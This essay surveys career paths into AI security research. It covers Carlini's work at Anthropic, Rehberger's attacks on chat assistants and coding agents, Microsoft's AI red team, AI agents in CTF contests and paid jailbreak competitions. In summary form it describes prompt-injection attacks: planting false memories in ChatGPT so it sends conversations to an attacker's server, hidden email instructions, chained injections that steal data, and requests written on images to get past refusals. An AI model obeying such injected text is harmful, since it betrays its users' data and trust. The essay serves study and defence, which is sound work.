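This is one side of a dispute, and Carlini shared the details of his complaints only with his Google colleagues. DeepMind had not stopped such work altogether. The extraction attack on OpenAI's models was published in 2024, while he was there, and several DeepMind researchers co-authored the study of twelve defences after he had left. But if senior people had to push to publish, the rules probably restricted junior colleagues more, since they are less able to ignore them.

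He spent several months choosing what to do next. Besides Anthropic, he considered founding a nonprofit for security research. He had several interested funders for it and had worked out much of the logistics. He also thought briefly about applying for a university post.

He chose Anthropic mainly because he studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at building things than at advising people, and a job at a university or a nonprofit would have involved a lot of advising. Finally, if Anthropic turned out badly, he could leave after two months without harming anyone else, whereas he would have had to commit two or three years to a nonprofit or faculty job to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time. He promised Anthropic one year.

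The argument about influence applies to anyone who studies large models, and universities have no good answer to it. The preference for building over advising is personal, and someone who loves teaching could choose a faculty job by the same reasoning. Pay does not come up in the statement, but people seldom discuss it when they announce a new job.

Before accepting, Carlini spent well over twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers. As far as he could tell, they shared his view of publication. The company kept its work on training better models and designing products private, but published research on safety because it did not want safety to be a competitive advantage. Carlini admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also called it a huge privilege to dictate the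 terms of his own employment.

Laboratories can therefore compete for researchers by offering freedom to publish, which adds nothing to salaries but may result in papers that embarrass the laboratory. However, a new graduate without Carlini's reputation would have to rely on the company's ordinary approval process, because a promise to one famous recruit is not a general policy.

### Back to ordinary software

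At Anthropic, Carlini at first continued to study attacks on models, including in the poisoning study and the work on the twelve defences. In 2026 he turned to using models to find flaws in ordinary software. That February he co-wrote a report on Claude's search for unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software. The search found more than 500. The same month, as Simon Willison noted on his weblog, Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor.

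In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, including Carlini, reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

Carlini told a security conference that he had found several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 23 years. In April he was the first author of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's report on a model that the company gave only to selected partners because of the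 model's hacking ability. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than ever before. In May he co-wrote *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), which examines how well models turn a flaw into a working attack.

Despite more than a decade of experience in attack research, he had been unable to find the kernel flaws until he had a model search for them. The laboratory's own products were thus starting to surpass one of the skills he had brought to it. His team has continued this work. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The post credits the Frontier Red Team, which also produced the Mythos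 report, and names no individuals.

Carlini stayed at Anthropic after his promised year ended in March 2026. Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) introduced him in late April as working there. In June, Willison relayed an Axios report that Carlini and two others from the company were due to meet the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays him to find out whether hackers could use its models for espionage, theft or sabotage, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

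Two of his collaborators seem to have made the same move. Milad Nasr and Andreas Terzis both co-wrote the April report on Mythos, although the study of twelve defences had listed Nasr at OpenAI and Terzis at Google DeepMind. Authorship does not prove employment, but Anthropic had probably recruited both by then. If so, it gained two experienced hybrid researchers from its closest rivals. At least three people from the study of twelve defences were now spending some of their time on flaws in ordinary software, which may leave them less time to work on attacks on models.

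### The groups that train such people

Several university groups did similar work alongside Wagner's at Berkeley. Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot worked at Penn State on the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke. Carlini's 2016 attack ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent and repeated the process twenty times to tune the attack. Within about a year, Aleksander Madry and his students at MIT simplified it by keeping the altered image within a fixed distance of the original. Carlini concedes that their attack was better because it was simpler.

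ETH Zurich, where Florian Tramèr works, is a more recent source of these researchers. Javier Rando, for example, belonged to both ETH Zurich and Anthropic during the later poisoning study, whereas Carlini finished his doctorate before he joined a laboratory.

Some of the teaching also happens inside companies. When the Cognitive Revolution interviewer counted 21 papers under Carlini's name in 2024, Carlini replied that he thought of perhaps three as his own. He tried to keep at least half his time for papers he led. On many of the others, he went to weekly meetings, steered experiments and helped with the writing, much as a professor would. For one paper, on open models that developers had tried to make impossible to retrain for harmful purposes, a couple of students did all the technical work and Carlini helped them think through what a fair test would be.

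A laboratory that hires such a researcher doesn't necessarily take a teacher away from the universities, as long as it lets the researcher work with outside students and publish the results. Restricting publication also limits the training of people the laboratory will later want to hire.

### Red teamers from language research

Most academics who red-team language models have a different background from Carlini's. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* found its interviewees by searching public sites for collections of prompts written or gathered to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The final collection contained 107 datasets and repositories.

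| Origin | Datasets and repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities alone | 39 | 36% |
| Universities and companies together | 34 | 32% |
| Companies alone | 19 | 18% |
| Open-source communities | 15 | 14% |

Universities contributed to 73 of the 107, or 68%. This share overstates their role in red teaming as a whole, because companies keep much of their own work confidential. Still, anyone recruiting based on published work will mostly consider people with university connections.

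The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose data had the most downloads, approvals and citations, and interviewed the 22 who accepted. All had a background in computer science. Most specialised in language models or language processing, and four named machine learning or reinforcement learning. Few were security specialists, probably because the researchers had screened out work on security exploits and code generation. Six interviewees had been doing this work for about two years and seven for one, while many had started only a few months earlier.

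Their training shaped how they saw the job. Twenty of the 22 described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and judged a method by its attack success rate and how much of the space it covered. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen studied single exchanges with a model, although several said that real attacks often develop over a longer conversation. They usually described the target as a model with no other software attached.

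One interviewee, a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts because it added little "in terms of technology". Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people rewriting prompts by hand often beat the automated methods. University training may therefore discourage one of the more effective ways to attack a language model, because a new algorithm makes a better paper than a cleverly worded prompt. The interviewee's dislike is only one person's taste, but the preference for general methods is widespread in machine learning.

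### A shorter way in

Carlini's doctorate took about five years, but research fellowships offer a quicker start. MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a project lasting months. It lists Carlini as a mentor and an Anthropic research scientist who studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models". He had said that he was better at building than at advising, but guiding a fellow through one project is a much smaller commitment than running a university group.

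In a few months, a fellow can learn to ask why an attack failed before declaring a defence sound, but cannot gain the experience Carlini had from years of writing attack papers before he worked on neural networks. A fellowship is therefore likely to suit someone who already knows either security or machine learning well and needs guidance in the other. It also lets a laboratory assess a possible recruit over several months of real research.

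### How far the case generalises

Carlini attributes the success of the 2016 paper mostly to luck. Researchers knew only a little about adversarial examples at the time, so there were plenty of easy ideas left, and deep learning had just become fashionable. He had not read the older papers on adversarial machine learning. He says someone else would have done the work just as well if he hadn't, and Madry's group quickly improved on the attack, which suggests that he is right.

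A doctoral student who took up the same problem now would find it crowded. In 2024 Carlini said that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on it in ten years, with very limited progress on defences. Attacks on language models may offer a better opening. One interviewee in the red-teaming study thought the field was only about a year and a half old, and research on adversarial examples was at roughly that stage when Carlini started working on it.

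His bargaining power is much harder to reproduce. Because he was already well known, he could choose between a laboratory and a nonprofit with interested funders, and could get assurances about publication. Most graduates of the same university groups will not have these advantages when they negotiate.

How he combined the two fields is a more useful guide. He learned to attack systems first, then picked up enough machine learning to break a leading defence within about a year. He adds that having recently been a beginner made it easier to explain the subject to other security researchers. But he had a mathematics degree, an experienced adviser and no clients that year, so someone learning machine learning alongside a full-time security job will probably need longer.

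## From penetration testing to attacks on language models

Johann Rehberger also moved from security to machine learning, but in mid-career and outside any university. He publishes as wunderwuzzi on his site, Embrace the Red. He began as a development consultant at Microsoft Austria, then joined the company's database division in Redmond. In a 2025 podcast interview, Strike Graph's *Hijacking AI Memory*, he recalled that he wrote code slowly because he kept thinking about what could go wrong. The same habit made him quick to spot flaws in other people's code, and Microsoft's security team asked him to join.

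He led penetration tests and then set up a red team for Azure Data, the part of Microsoft's cloud business that ran databases and, at the time, its machine-learning platform. In conventional security, a red team attacks its own organisation as a real intruder would. He later built another red team at Uber and now directs the one at the games company Electronic Arts, according to his *Speaker Profile* on the website of the CCC, a German hacker association.

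### Learning machine learning with a husky detector

The earliest posts on Embrace The Red, from December 2018 onwards, cover conventional attacks, such as entering cloud accounts with stolen browser cookies, phishing, and searching for passwords on company machines. Rehberger's handbook for red teams came out in April 2020 and included a section on attacking AI and machine learning. But he had mostly encountered machine learning as a user and had never looked closely at how training worked.

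He spent three or four months on books, videos and online courses, including one by the machine-learning teacher Andrew Ng. He wanted an intuition for training and parameters, and didn't expect to explain everything perfectly. The author biography from his publisher, Packt, describes him as working independently around then, so he probably had more time to study than a tester with a full-time job.

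Between 1 September and 26 November 2020, Rehberger published a series of posts about Husky AI, a website he had built to detect whether an uploaded picture showed a husky. In *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, on Embrace The Red, he explained that his first model was a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the picture's pixel values and converts it into a probability. He also had to collect and clean the pictures, choose a measure of accuracy, improve the model and put it behind a public interface.

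In Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he then approached the system as he would have any new one, diagramming how data moved between its parts and looking for places where an attacker could interfere. Microsoft's threat-modelling software suggested 96 threats, many of them repetitive. He sorted threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist with six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

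Most attacks on machine learning fitted the checklist easily, but pictures altered to fool the classifier did not. He classed them as spoofing in the main text and as tampering in the appendix. In such an attack, the classifier runs as its developer intended but gives the wrong answer. Nobody impersonates a user or changes a file, and conventional security has little experience with this kind of failure.

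Rehberger chose nine threats to turn into attacks. Three were ways of finding pictures that the model would get wrong. The other six involved files, software libraries or records of who had changed what, and testers could attempt most of them with skills they already had. For example, he noticed that the standard functions for loading a model did not check whether anyone had tampered with the file. Security engineers routinely sign important files to guard against tampering, but he had seen hardly any public discussion of signing models.

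Rehberger started with the attack closest to his own trade, trying many images until one fooled the model. In Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, he compared this to fuzzing, a common way to test a program by feeding it unexpected input until something breaks. He then made small changes to existing pictures, turned to a library of academic attacks in October, and in late November used a network that generated fake huskies. In his overview of the series, he added that familiar problems such as weak access control and exposed passwords also put machine-learning systems at risk.

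Rehberger probably needed a little over half a year, including courses, to get from the basics to a broad set of working attacks. Carlini and Wagner took up to a year, but they invented a new attack, while Rehberger mostly applied known methods to a small model of his own. He already had more than fifteen years of security experience, so the half-year covers only the time he took to add machine learning, and a beginner in both fields would need much longer.

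### The same habits on chat assistants

When ChatGPT appeared, Rehberger used it daily for work and looked for flaws as he went. He expected OpenAI to add long-term memory and was already thinking about how to attack it. On the day he learned the feature had been released, he stopped at a coffee shop to try it.

He found that an uploaded document, and later a web page, could make ChatGPT store a false memory, for instance that he was 102 years old. Because memories carry over into later conversations, he then planted an instruction that made ChatGPT send every exchange with the user to an outside server. OpenAI had already blocked this kind of leak on its website but not in its iPhone and Mac apps, where the full attack worked for a couple of months. In a later version of the attack, ChatGPT fetched new instructions from the attacker, much as a hacked computer does.

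This attack worked without gradients because outside text could reach the model, the model could write to a memory, and its answers could carry data out. Rehberger had spent years finding where untrusted input enters a system and combining small flaws into larger ones. To attack language models, he also had to learn that they may treat any text they read as an instruction.

He also applied security's three traditional goals of keeping data confidential, accurate and available. To demonstrate a loss of availability, he put hidden instructions in an email that made Apple's summary feature report that it was unavailable. When he later asked Google's Gemini to analyse the same inbox, it replied that Apple Intelligence was unavailable. Both assistants had the same weakness even though the companies had built them separately, so a tester who understands it in one product can look for it in others.

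Coordinated disclosure was harder to apply to language models. OpenAI's bug bounty did not at first cover prompt injection, and its staff closed several of his reports without passing them to the engineers. By 2025, many bug bounties accepted prompt injection, and he described OpenAI as very receptive. He still objected to companies keeping their fixes secret, because outsiders then cannot judge how strong they are.

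### Twenty-nine posts in a month

In August 2025 Rehberger ran the Month of AI Bugs, a series of 29 posts mostly about coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's behalf. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called it a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread these flaws were, almost three years after people had started discussing them. The list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* names fifteen products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer. The titles fall into a few groups:

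| Subject of the post, going by its title | Posts |
|---|---|
| Stealing or leaking data | 12 |
| Running an attacker's commands, or opening the agent's computer to outsiders | 9 |
| Instructions that the user cannot see | 4 |
| Other, including a faulty file-access check and a demonstration of an AI virus | 4 |

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the project's conference paper, traces the worst results to indirect prompt injection. It attributes them to product designs that relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated the agent too weakly and let it act without human approval. An experienced tester could make the same criticisms of ordinary software. Some companies fixed the flaws quickly, while others were slow or did nothing. Rehberger said on the project's website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that he would also publicise cases where a company did not respond, to encourage it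 to act. That warns users but may also alert attackers to an unfixed flaw.

The 29 posts are good evidence that the problem is common across products, but weaker evidence of how often any one attack works. Rehberger told Strike Graph that his command channel into ChatGPT worked "very reliably", but he gave no success rate. He had also noticed that ChatGPT occasionally asked before saving a memory, and guessed that it did so when the signs of an attack were strong. To check that guess, he would need many trials with both suspicious and innocent text.

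### Microsoft's AI red team

The AI red team at Microsoft, Rehberger's former employer, also grew out of conventional red teaming. Microsoft established it in 2018, and it first worked on ordinary security vulnerabilities and on inputs that fooled older kinds of model. Between 2021 and October 2024, it tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and 24 colleagues, 2025) sets out eight lessons from this work.

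Not everyone on the Microsoft team came from penetration testing. Its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, works on machine learning and security together. The host of The CyberWire's *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson* (2023) described the team as an interdisciplinary group of researchers and engineers. Giorgio Severi was a doctoral student at Northeastern University when he and Will Pearce, a red-team lead at Microsoft, presented *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021). Roman Lutz joined in November 2023 after nearly two years as a responsible-AI engineer at Microsoft, according to Lutz's website. Microsoft could recruit people who already knew machine learning, which Rehberger had to learn himself.

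One of the eight lessons is that "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. For example, a model that usually refused dangerous requests in text often complied when the request was written on a picture. In another operation, the team chained several handmade prompt injections to discover a product's internal functions, have the product write a script that used them, and steal private data. In a third product, an outdated video component could give an attacker access to internal resources without a clever prompt.

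The team also cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

These examples show that simple attacks can be enough, but not how often. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no success rates and do not compare simple and gradient-based attacks on the same targets. They also recommend trying simple techniques first, as real attackers do, so we would expect many of their successes to be simple. Nasr and colleagues' test of twelve defences is stronger evidence, because people and algorithms attacked the same defences and the people often did better.

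Even when the attacks are simple, a tester may need to learn new skills. Two of the paper's five case studies involve no attacker. In one, the team checked an image generator for gender bias by describing people without giving their gender, producing 50 pictures from each description and labelling them by hand. In the other, it examined how a chatbot responded to users in distress, and it is developing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Both studies depended more on sampling and subject knowledge than on exploitation. The team also built PyRIT, an open-source program that automates attacks, partly to run enough of them to estimate how likely a failure was.

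Knowledge of models also helps a tester choose which attacks to try. A small model may not understand encoded requests, so testing it with them wastes time. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family generally followed instructions better, which may also make them easier to manipulate. Rehberger likewise told Strike Graph that better models also follow an attacker's instructions better.

### Products more often than training

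One objection to this route is that it leads researchers to attack finished products and seldom the training process. Rehberger's record largely supports it. His list of threats to Husky AI included tampering with the training pictures, but the attacker had to break into the computer that stored them. He ruled out poisoning through uploaded pictures because Husky AI did not learn from its users. His posts on backdoors, the latest from 2024, concern changes to saved model files, and all the August 2025 posts concern products or tools around them. These series include nothing like the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

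Microsoft's team came closer by taking part in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles on Phi-3, in which testers find failures, developers tune the model in response and the testers try again. The team also tested Phi-3.5 and found that refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But the team's job is only to find risks, while product teams develop the remedies. None of its five case studies is an attack on training data.

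Access and money probably explain much of this pattern. Rehberger could test the coding agent Devin for $500, according to the title of one of his posts, but an outsider cannot experiment on a laboratory's training run. Testers' skills are still useful in research on attacks against training. In a study like Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues' work on lapsed web domains, a tester could do the security work immediately but would need experience running experiments to measure the damage to a model.

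### Courses for testers

Rehberger assembled his own curriculum, as other testers had to. *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog of the security firm SpecterOps, describes reading hundreds of pages of academic research and finding that a good part of it assumed white-box access, which testers often lack. Training companies now sell testers quicker ways to learn the field.

Hack The Box, which runs online hacking exercises, sells a path called AI Red Teamer. The first module introduces machine learning, neural networks and language models. It has 24 sections and takes an estimated eight hours, according to ch3ngo's *AI Red Teamer by HackTheBox review*. Another reviewer, 0xhackerfren, considered it an excellent survey but noted that it involved no coding or multivariable calculus. The second module is about using AI in security work. Another, *Introduction to Red Teaming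 AI* by vautia, covers common flaws in machine-learning systems and attacks on their components. Students pay with "cubes", the site's currency. Monthly subscriptions supply 200, 500 or 1,000 cubes at discounts of 11%, 27% and 36% respectively, so the cost depends on the plan and how quickly a student works.

Much of Infosec Institute's *Machine Learning for Red Team Hackers Learning Path* teaches students to use AI as a tool against other targets, so it is only partly relevant to someone who wants to attack AI systems. In one course, almost two hours long, students build a neural network that gets past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. The path also covers deepfakes and backdoors in models, and includes a 35-question assessment. The SANS Institute, a large security training company, offers *SEC536*, whose full title, *Adversarial AI - Penetration Testing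 AI Systems*, suggests a focus on deployed systems.

The missing calculus matters because gradients come from multivariable calculus. Without it, a student can run someone else's gradient-based attack but would struggle to work out, as Carlini and Wagner did, why such an attack has failed and how to fix it. Time is also a limit. Three months of study at ten hours a week comes to about 130 hours, sixteen times the length of Hack The Box's opening module. Rehberger then spent about three more months publishing his work on Husky AI.

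Hack The Box calls a deep understanding of these vulnerabilities "crucial" for testers who assess machine-learning systems. The company profits if testers believe this, and the two cases only partly support the claim. Rehberger valued the intuition he gained from his studies, but his most serious findings depended mainly on his existing knowledge of system boundaries and permissions. A course is therefore likely to help an experienced tester more than a newcomer to security.

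Finding a previously unreported flaw is stronger evidence of research ability than a certificate or a good quiz score, because the people who write the exercises already know the answers. Testers who want practice without a set solution can build a model, put it online and attack it, as Rehberger did with Husky AI. He published the code so that others could try.

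## Hacking competitions as a way in

Competitions are a way into the field for people without a doctorate like Carlini's or years in security like Rehberger's. Most are open to anyone and publish their results, so an unknown student who beats professionals has something to show an employer. The best known are capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), which test ordinary hacking. In some newer contests, entrants attack AI models for prize money, and the organisers sometimes hire them afterwards.

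### How a CTF works

In the usual format, called Jeopardy after the American quiz show, the organisers publish a board of puzzles in categories such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). For example, the organisers might build a small website with a SQL injection flaw and keep the flag in a part of the database that visitors should not see. A player who extracts the flag submits it, and the scoring system checks it immediately. Puzzles usually lose value as more teams solve them, so a hard one can be worth ten times as much as an easy one.

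Another format is the cyber defence competition, in which student teams keep a network running while hackers working for the organisers attack it. In King of the Hill, teams compete to take control of a single target and hold it.

The website CTFtime maintains a worldwide calendar and ranking, and gives events different weights. The 2026 qualifier for the contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, had a weight of 63.22.

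Employers have good reason to look at such a ranking. A flag is either right or wrong, so candidates cannot raise their scores by presenting themselves well, and the largest contests compare thousands of entrants on the same puzzles. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by an experienced player, treats recruitment by CTF results as an established practice but names no employers who recruit this way.

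Even before AI, a ranking needed careful reading because it usually belongs to a team. About 73 people played for the joint Brazilian team pwn de queijo in the 2026 DEF CON qualifier, according to Cloudlabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). An employer meeting one of them would still have to ask which puzzles that person solved.

### From one near-complete board to sixteen

Anthropic (2025) entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025. Two were cyber defence contests and five were CTFs:

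| CTF in 2025 | Claude's result |
|---|---|
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 297th of 10,460 teams, 32 of 41 puzzles |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human contest | 30th of 161 teams, 19 of 20 puzzles |
| PlaidCTF | No puzzles solved |
| DEF CON qualifier | No puzzles solved |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies | 39th of about 180 teams, 15 of 30 puzzles |

At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and only two more in the next two days. At PlaidCTF it solved nothing, as did about 70% of the teams. So in the first half of 2025, a model could quickly solve a contest's easy puzzles, but the hard ones still separated the good teams from the rest.

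BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, runs a CTF with easy to medium puzzles and a first prize of $1,500. A tester at the consultancy Include Security played in 2025 and 2026 and described the change in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). In 2025 almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open, but it could solve only the easy puzzles, and only the winning team came close to solving them all. In 2026 sixteen teams solved every puzzle, and each puzzle was solved by at least 25 teams. The tester did not think the puzzles had become much easier.

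The top ten teams had automated the whole process. Their software watched for new puzzles, set several agents to work on each one and submitted the flags. Because so many teams finished, speed decided the ranking, and the winners ran several companies' models at the same time. The tester had come fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. With a $100-a-month subscription and a very simple request to Claude, the tester could solve nearly every puzzle, but not fast enough for the top ten.

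Sixteen entrants got full marks, so the competition is a poor measure of which of them is the most skilled. Their ranking reflected how fast their software ran and how much computing they could pay for. Building such software takes some ability, but the winners published theirs, so next year's entrants can start from a copy.

Agents did well at BearcatCTF 2026 as well as at BSidesSF. Qiushi, who built a group of agents for the contest, reports in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that they were left alone for 24 hours, solved 40 of 44 puzzles and came 20th of 362 teams.

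### The beginner's ladder

*The CTF scene is dead*, an essay published on 1 May 2026, is about open online contests, which anyone can enter from home. Its author started playing in 2021, on entering university, and won Australia's largest CTF several times with the team Blitzkrieg.

Agents now solve most easy and medium puzzles, so a team that refuses to use them is slower than its rivals, however skilled its members are. The more a team spends on AI, the faster it solves all the puzzles. Beginners used to measure their progress by solving more puzzles, placing higher and joining better teams. Now they see automated teams far above them and are tempted to use AI too, before they have developed the instincts it replaces. Puzzle writers have less reason to spend weeks on something an agent will finish in minutes. According to the essay, organisers cannot fix this, because they cannot enforce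 a ban online and puzzles designed to defeat AI tend to be unpleasant for people as well.

Some players compare AI in CTFs to chess engines, which did not put an end to chess. The author replies that chess players train with engines but are not allowed to use them during a game.

The security firm OtterSec shares some of these worries. Its *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* warns that beginners' progress will take much longer to show on the leaderboard than it used to, and that people who write puzzles to teach something will get no feedback.

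The essay is more convincing about rankings than about learning. Beginners can still solve puzzles by hand, and the author recommends practice sites such as picoGym and Hack The Box for that. They may learn as much there as before, but they have less to show for it in public. This is a disappointment for hobbyists, and it deprives people without a degree or a security job of one of the few cheap ways to be noticed by an employer.

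The claim that participation in hacking competitions is declining rests mostly on the impressions of one well-informed player. The player reports that well-known teams play less or not at all and that Plaid CTF, one of the contests where Claude solved nothing in 2025, is no longer running. Many members of the player's local team feel the same way.

### Harder contests

Agents have done less well in the most difficult contests. Include Security's tester wrote in 2026 that AI could not solve most of the puzzles at DEF CON or at hxp, another elite CTF, without human help. Since the hardest puzzles carry the most points, they still decided who won. At the DEF CON finals in August 2025, players solved two challenges with major help from language models, which were of little use on the rest. Georgia Tech reports that a tool brought by a member of the second-place team, Blue Water, completed a challenge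 there in record time, which surprised the team.

Results from 2026 are similar, with exceptions. In July an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the finals of Codegate, a South Korean contest, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) on the Korean news site Newsway. The New York Times reported in May that a team of up to 32 Claude agents finished seventh of 11 in a college cyber defence contest, behind six teams of eight students each (*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026). In April the organisers of a Singapore final seated 50 players in one room for six hours with five challenges. A finalist wrote in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) that the organisers had worked hard to make the challenges difficult for the latest models.

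The Benevolent Bureau of Birds took over DEF CON's main CTF in 2026 and ran the online qualifier from 22 to 24 May, with King of the Hill and live challenges alongside the usual puzzles. In August the conference also hosted a separate car hacking contest. The red team of AUTOCRYPT, a South Korean car-security firm, won it against 83 other teams (Walford, 2026, *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*). The team used several AI agents to look for vulnerabilities and completed every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours allowed, according to ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026). This account comes from AUTOCRYPT, which sells the AI platform it used. The firm had already come third in 2025, so its staff were clearly skilled, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the staff.

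According to the essay, the difficulty of the finals isn't reassuring, because very few people reach them and most of those who do come through easier qualifiers. If agents can win the qualifiers, some of the people best suited to the finals will never get in. Newcomers are also nowhere near that level, so a final that still tests human skill doesn't help them get a first job.

Hack The Box has the best data on how people and AI compare. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, summarised its report in August. In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams with and without AI. One human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. But across the field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. Among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69, so AI made less difference to the best players.

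That test is a year old, and Include Security's tester says the big change in CTFs came in the months just after it. Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, is more recent but harder to interpret, because teams chose whether to use agents. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had registered at least one agent, compared with 33 of the top 100, but strong teams may have adopted agents first. Teams could also have used AI from ordinary accounts. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, though the challenges also changed.

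Hack The Box's chief executive concluded that human judgment and hands-on skill were becoming more important, though the company sells training in both. Its figures support a narrower claim, that placing high among the strongest teams still depends partly on the people in them.

### Separate scoreboards

Some organisers have tried to keep a ranking of human players without AI. Hackfest, a large Canadian security event, used separate scoreboards for players with and without AI agents at its 2026 CTF. The team lead, dax, wrote in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (2026) that twice as many people signed up for the one without AI. Those players said they enjoyed the contest more because they did not feel they had to use agents to keep up. Hackfest plans something similar next year.

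The drawback was that the volunteers had to act as "AI police". When they suspected a team of cheating, the puzzle's designer questioned the players about it, which some designers were uncomfortable doing. This was feasible with fewer than 250 people at one venue but would be very hard online with thousands of teams.

UMassCTF (2026) also ran two divisions, a regular one and an "Old Fashioned" one, with the same puzzles. Its organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive. At EPFL, a Swiss university, the organisers of LakeCTF banned all generative AI, including automatic code completion. They wrote in *The no-LLM policy* that the best way to compete had become improving one's agents instead of learning a subject, and added, "This is insane." They held the final on campus so they could watch the competitors. EPFL says it brought together ten teams and 80 people for eight hours.

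Employers can trust a good result from a supervised event like these more than a place on an open online scoreboard. But far fewer people can attend, and students who cannot afford to travel to Switzerland or Quebec lose the main advantage of the old format, which was free entry.

Some puzzle designers have instead hidden instructions in their puzzles to mislead any agent that reads them. This defensive use of prompt injection takes some knowledge of how models behave to design well. Two groups of puzzles at Hackfest contained such traps, which some of the AI teams found annoying, while others wanted more. The International Capture The Flag competition, for students, went further in March 2026 by adding challenges about AI agents, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). CTFs have traditionally taught only the security half of what a hybrid researcher needs,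 and hardly any of Kakkad and colleagues' students had learned about adversarial machine learning from one. If more organisers add puzzles involving AI, future players may learn some machine learning as well as security.

### Prizes for attacking models

In the Gray Swan Arena, the AI model is the target from the start. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up that tests models for the large laboratories, opened this online platform after a first contest in autumn 2024. The company counted 631 participants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 100,000 attempts to get 25 models to break their rules. In its announcement, *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024), Gray Swan promised winners priority consideration for jobs and internships.

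*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later contest on indirect prompt injection. Participants faced 41 simulated situations in which an agent was doing a job for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. The agent's final answer also had to meet certain conditions, usually that it gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. In most situations, a program checked the action and a language model graded the answer.

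Participants could try an attack, see the agent's response and revise the text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The interface hid the models' names and changed their order for each person, so that participants would not all pick the same famous target.

Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5%. These rates exaggerate the danger from a stranger's email, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But the organisers counted each attack once, while a busy agent may read thousands of outside texts a day.

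The table compares these totals with those from a contest held in March and April 2025, the largest of its kind at the time, as described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The lower five rows are calculated from the upper five.

| | 2025 contest | Indirect prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
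| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attempts per success | 29 | 31 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | $86 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

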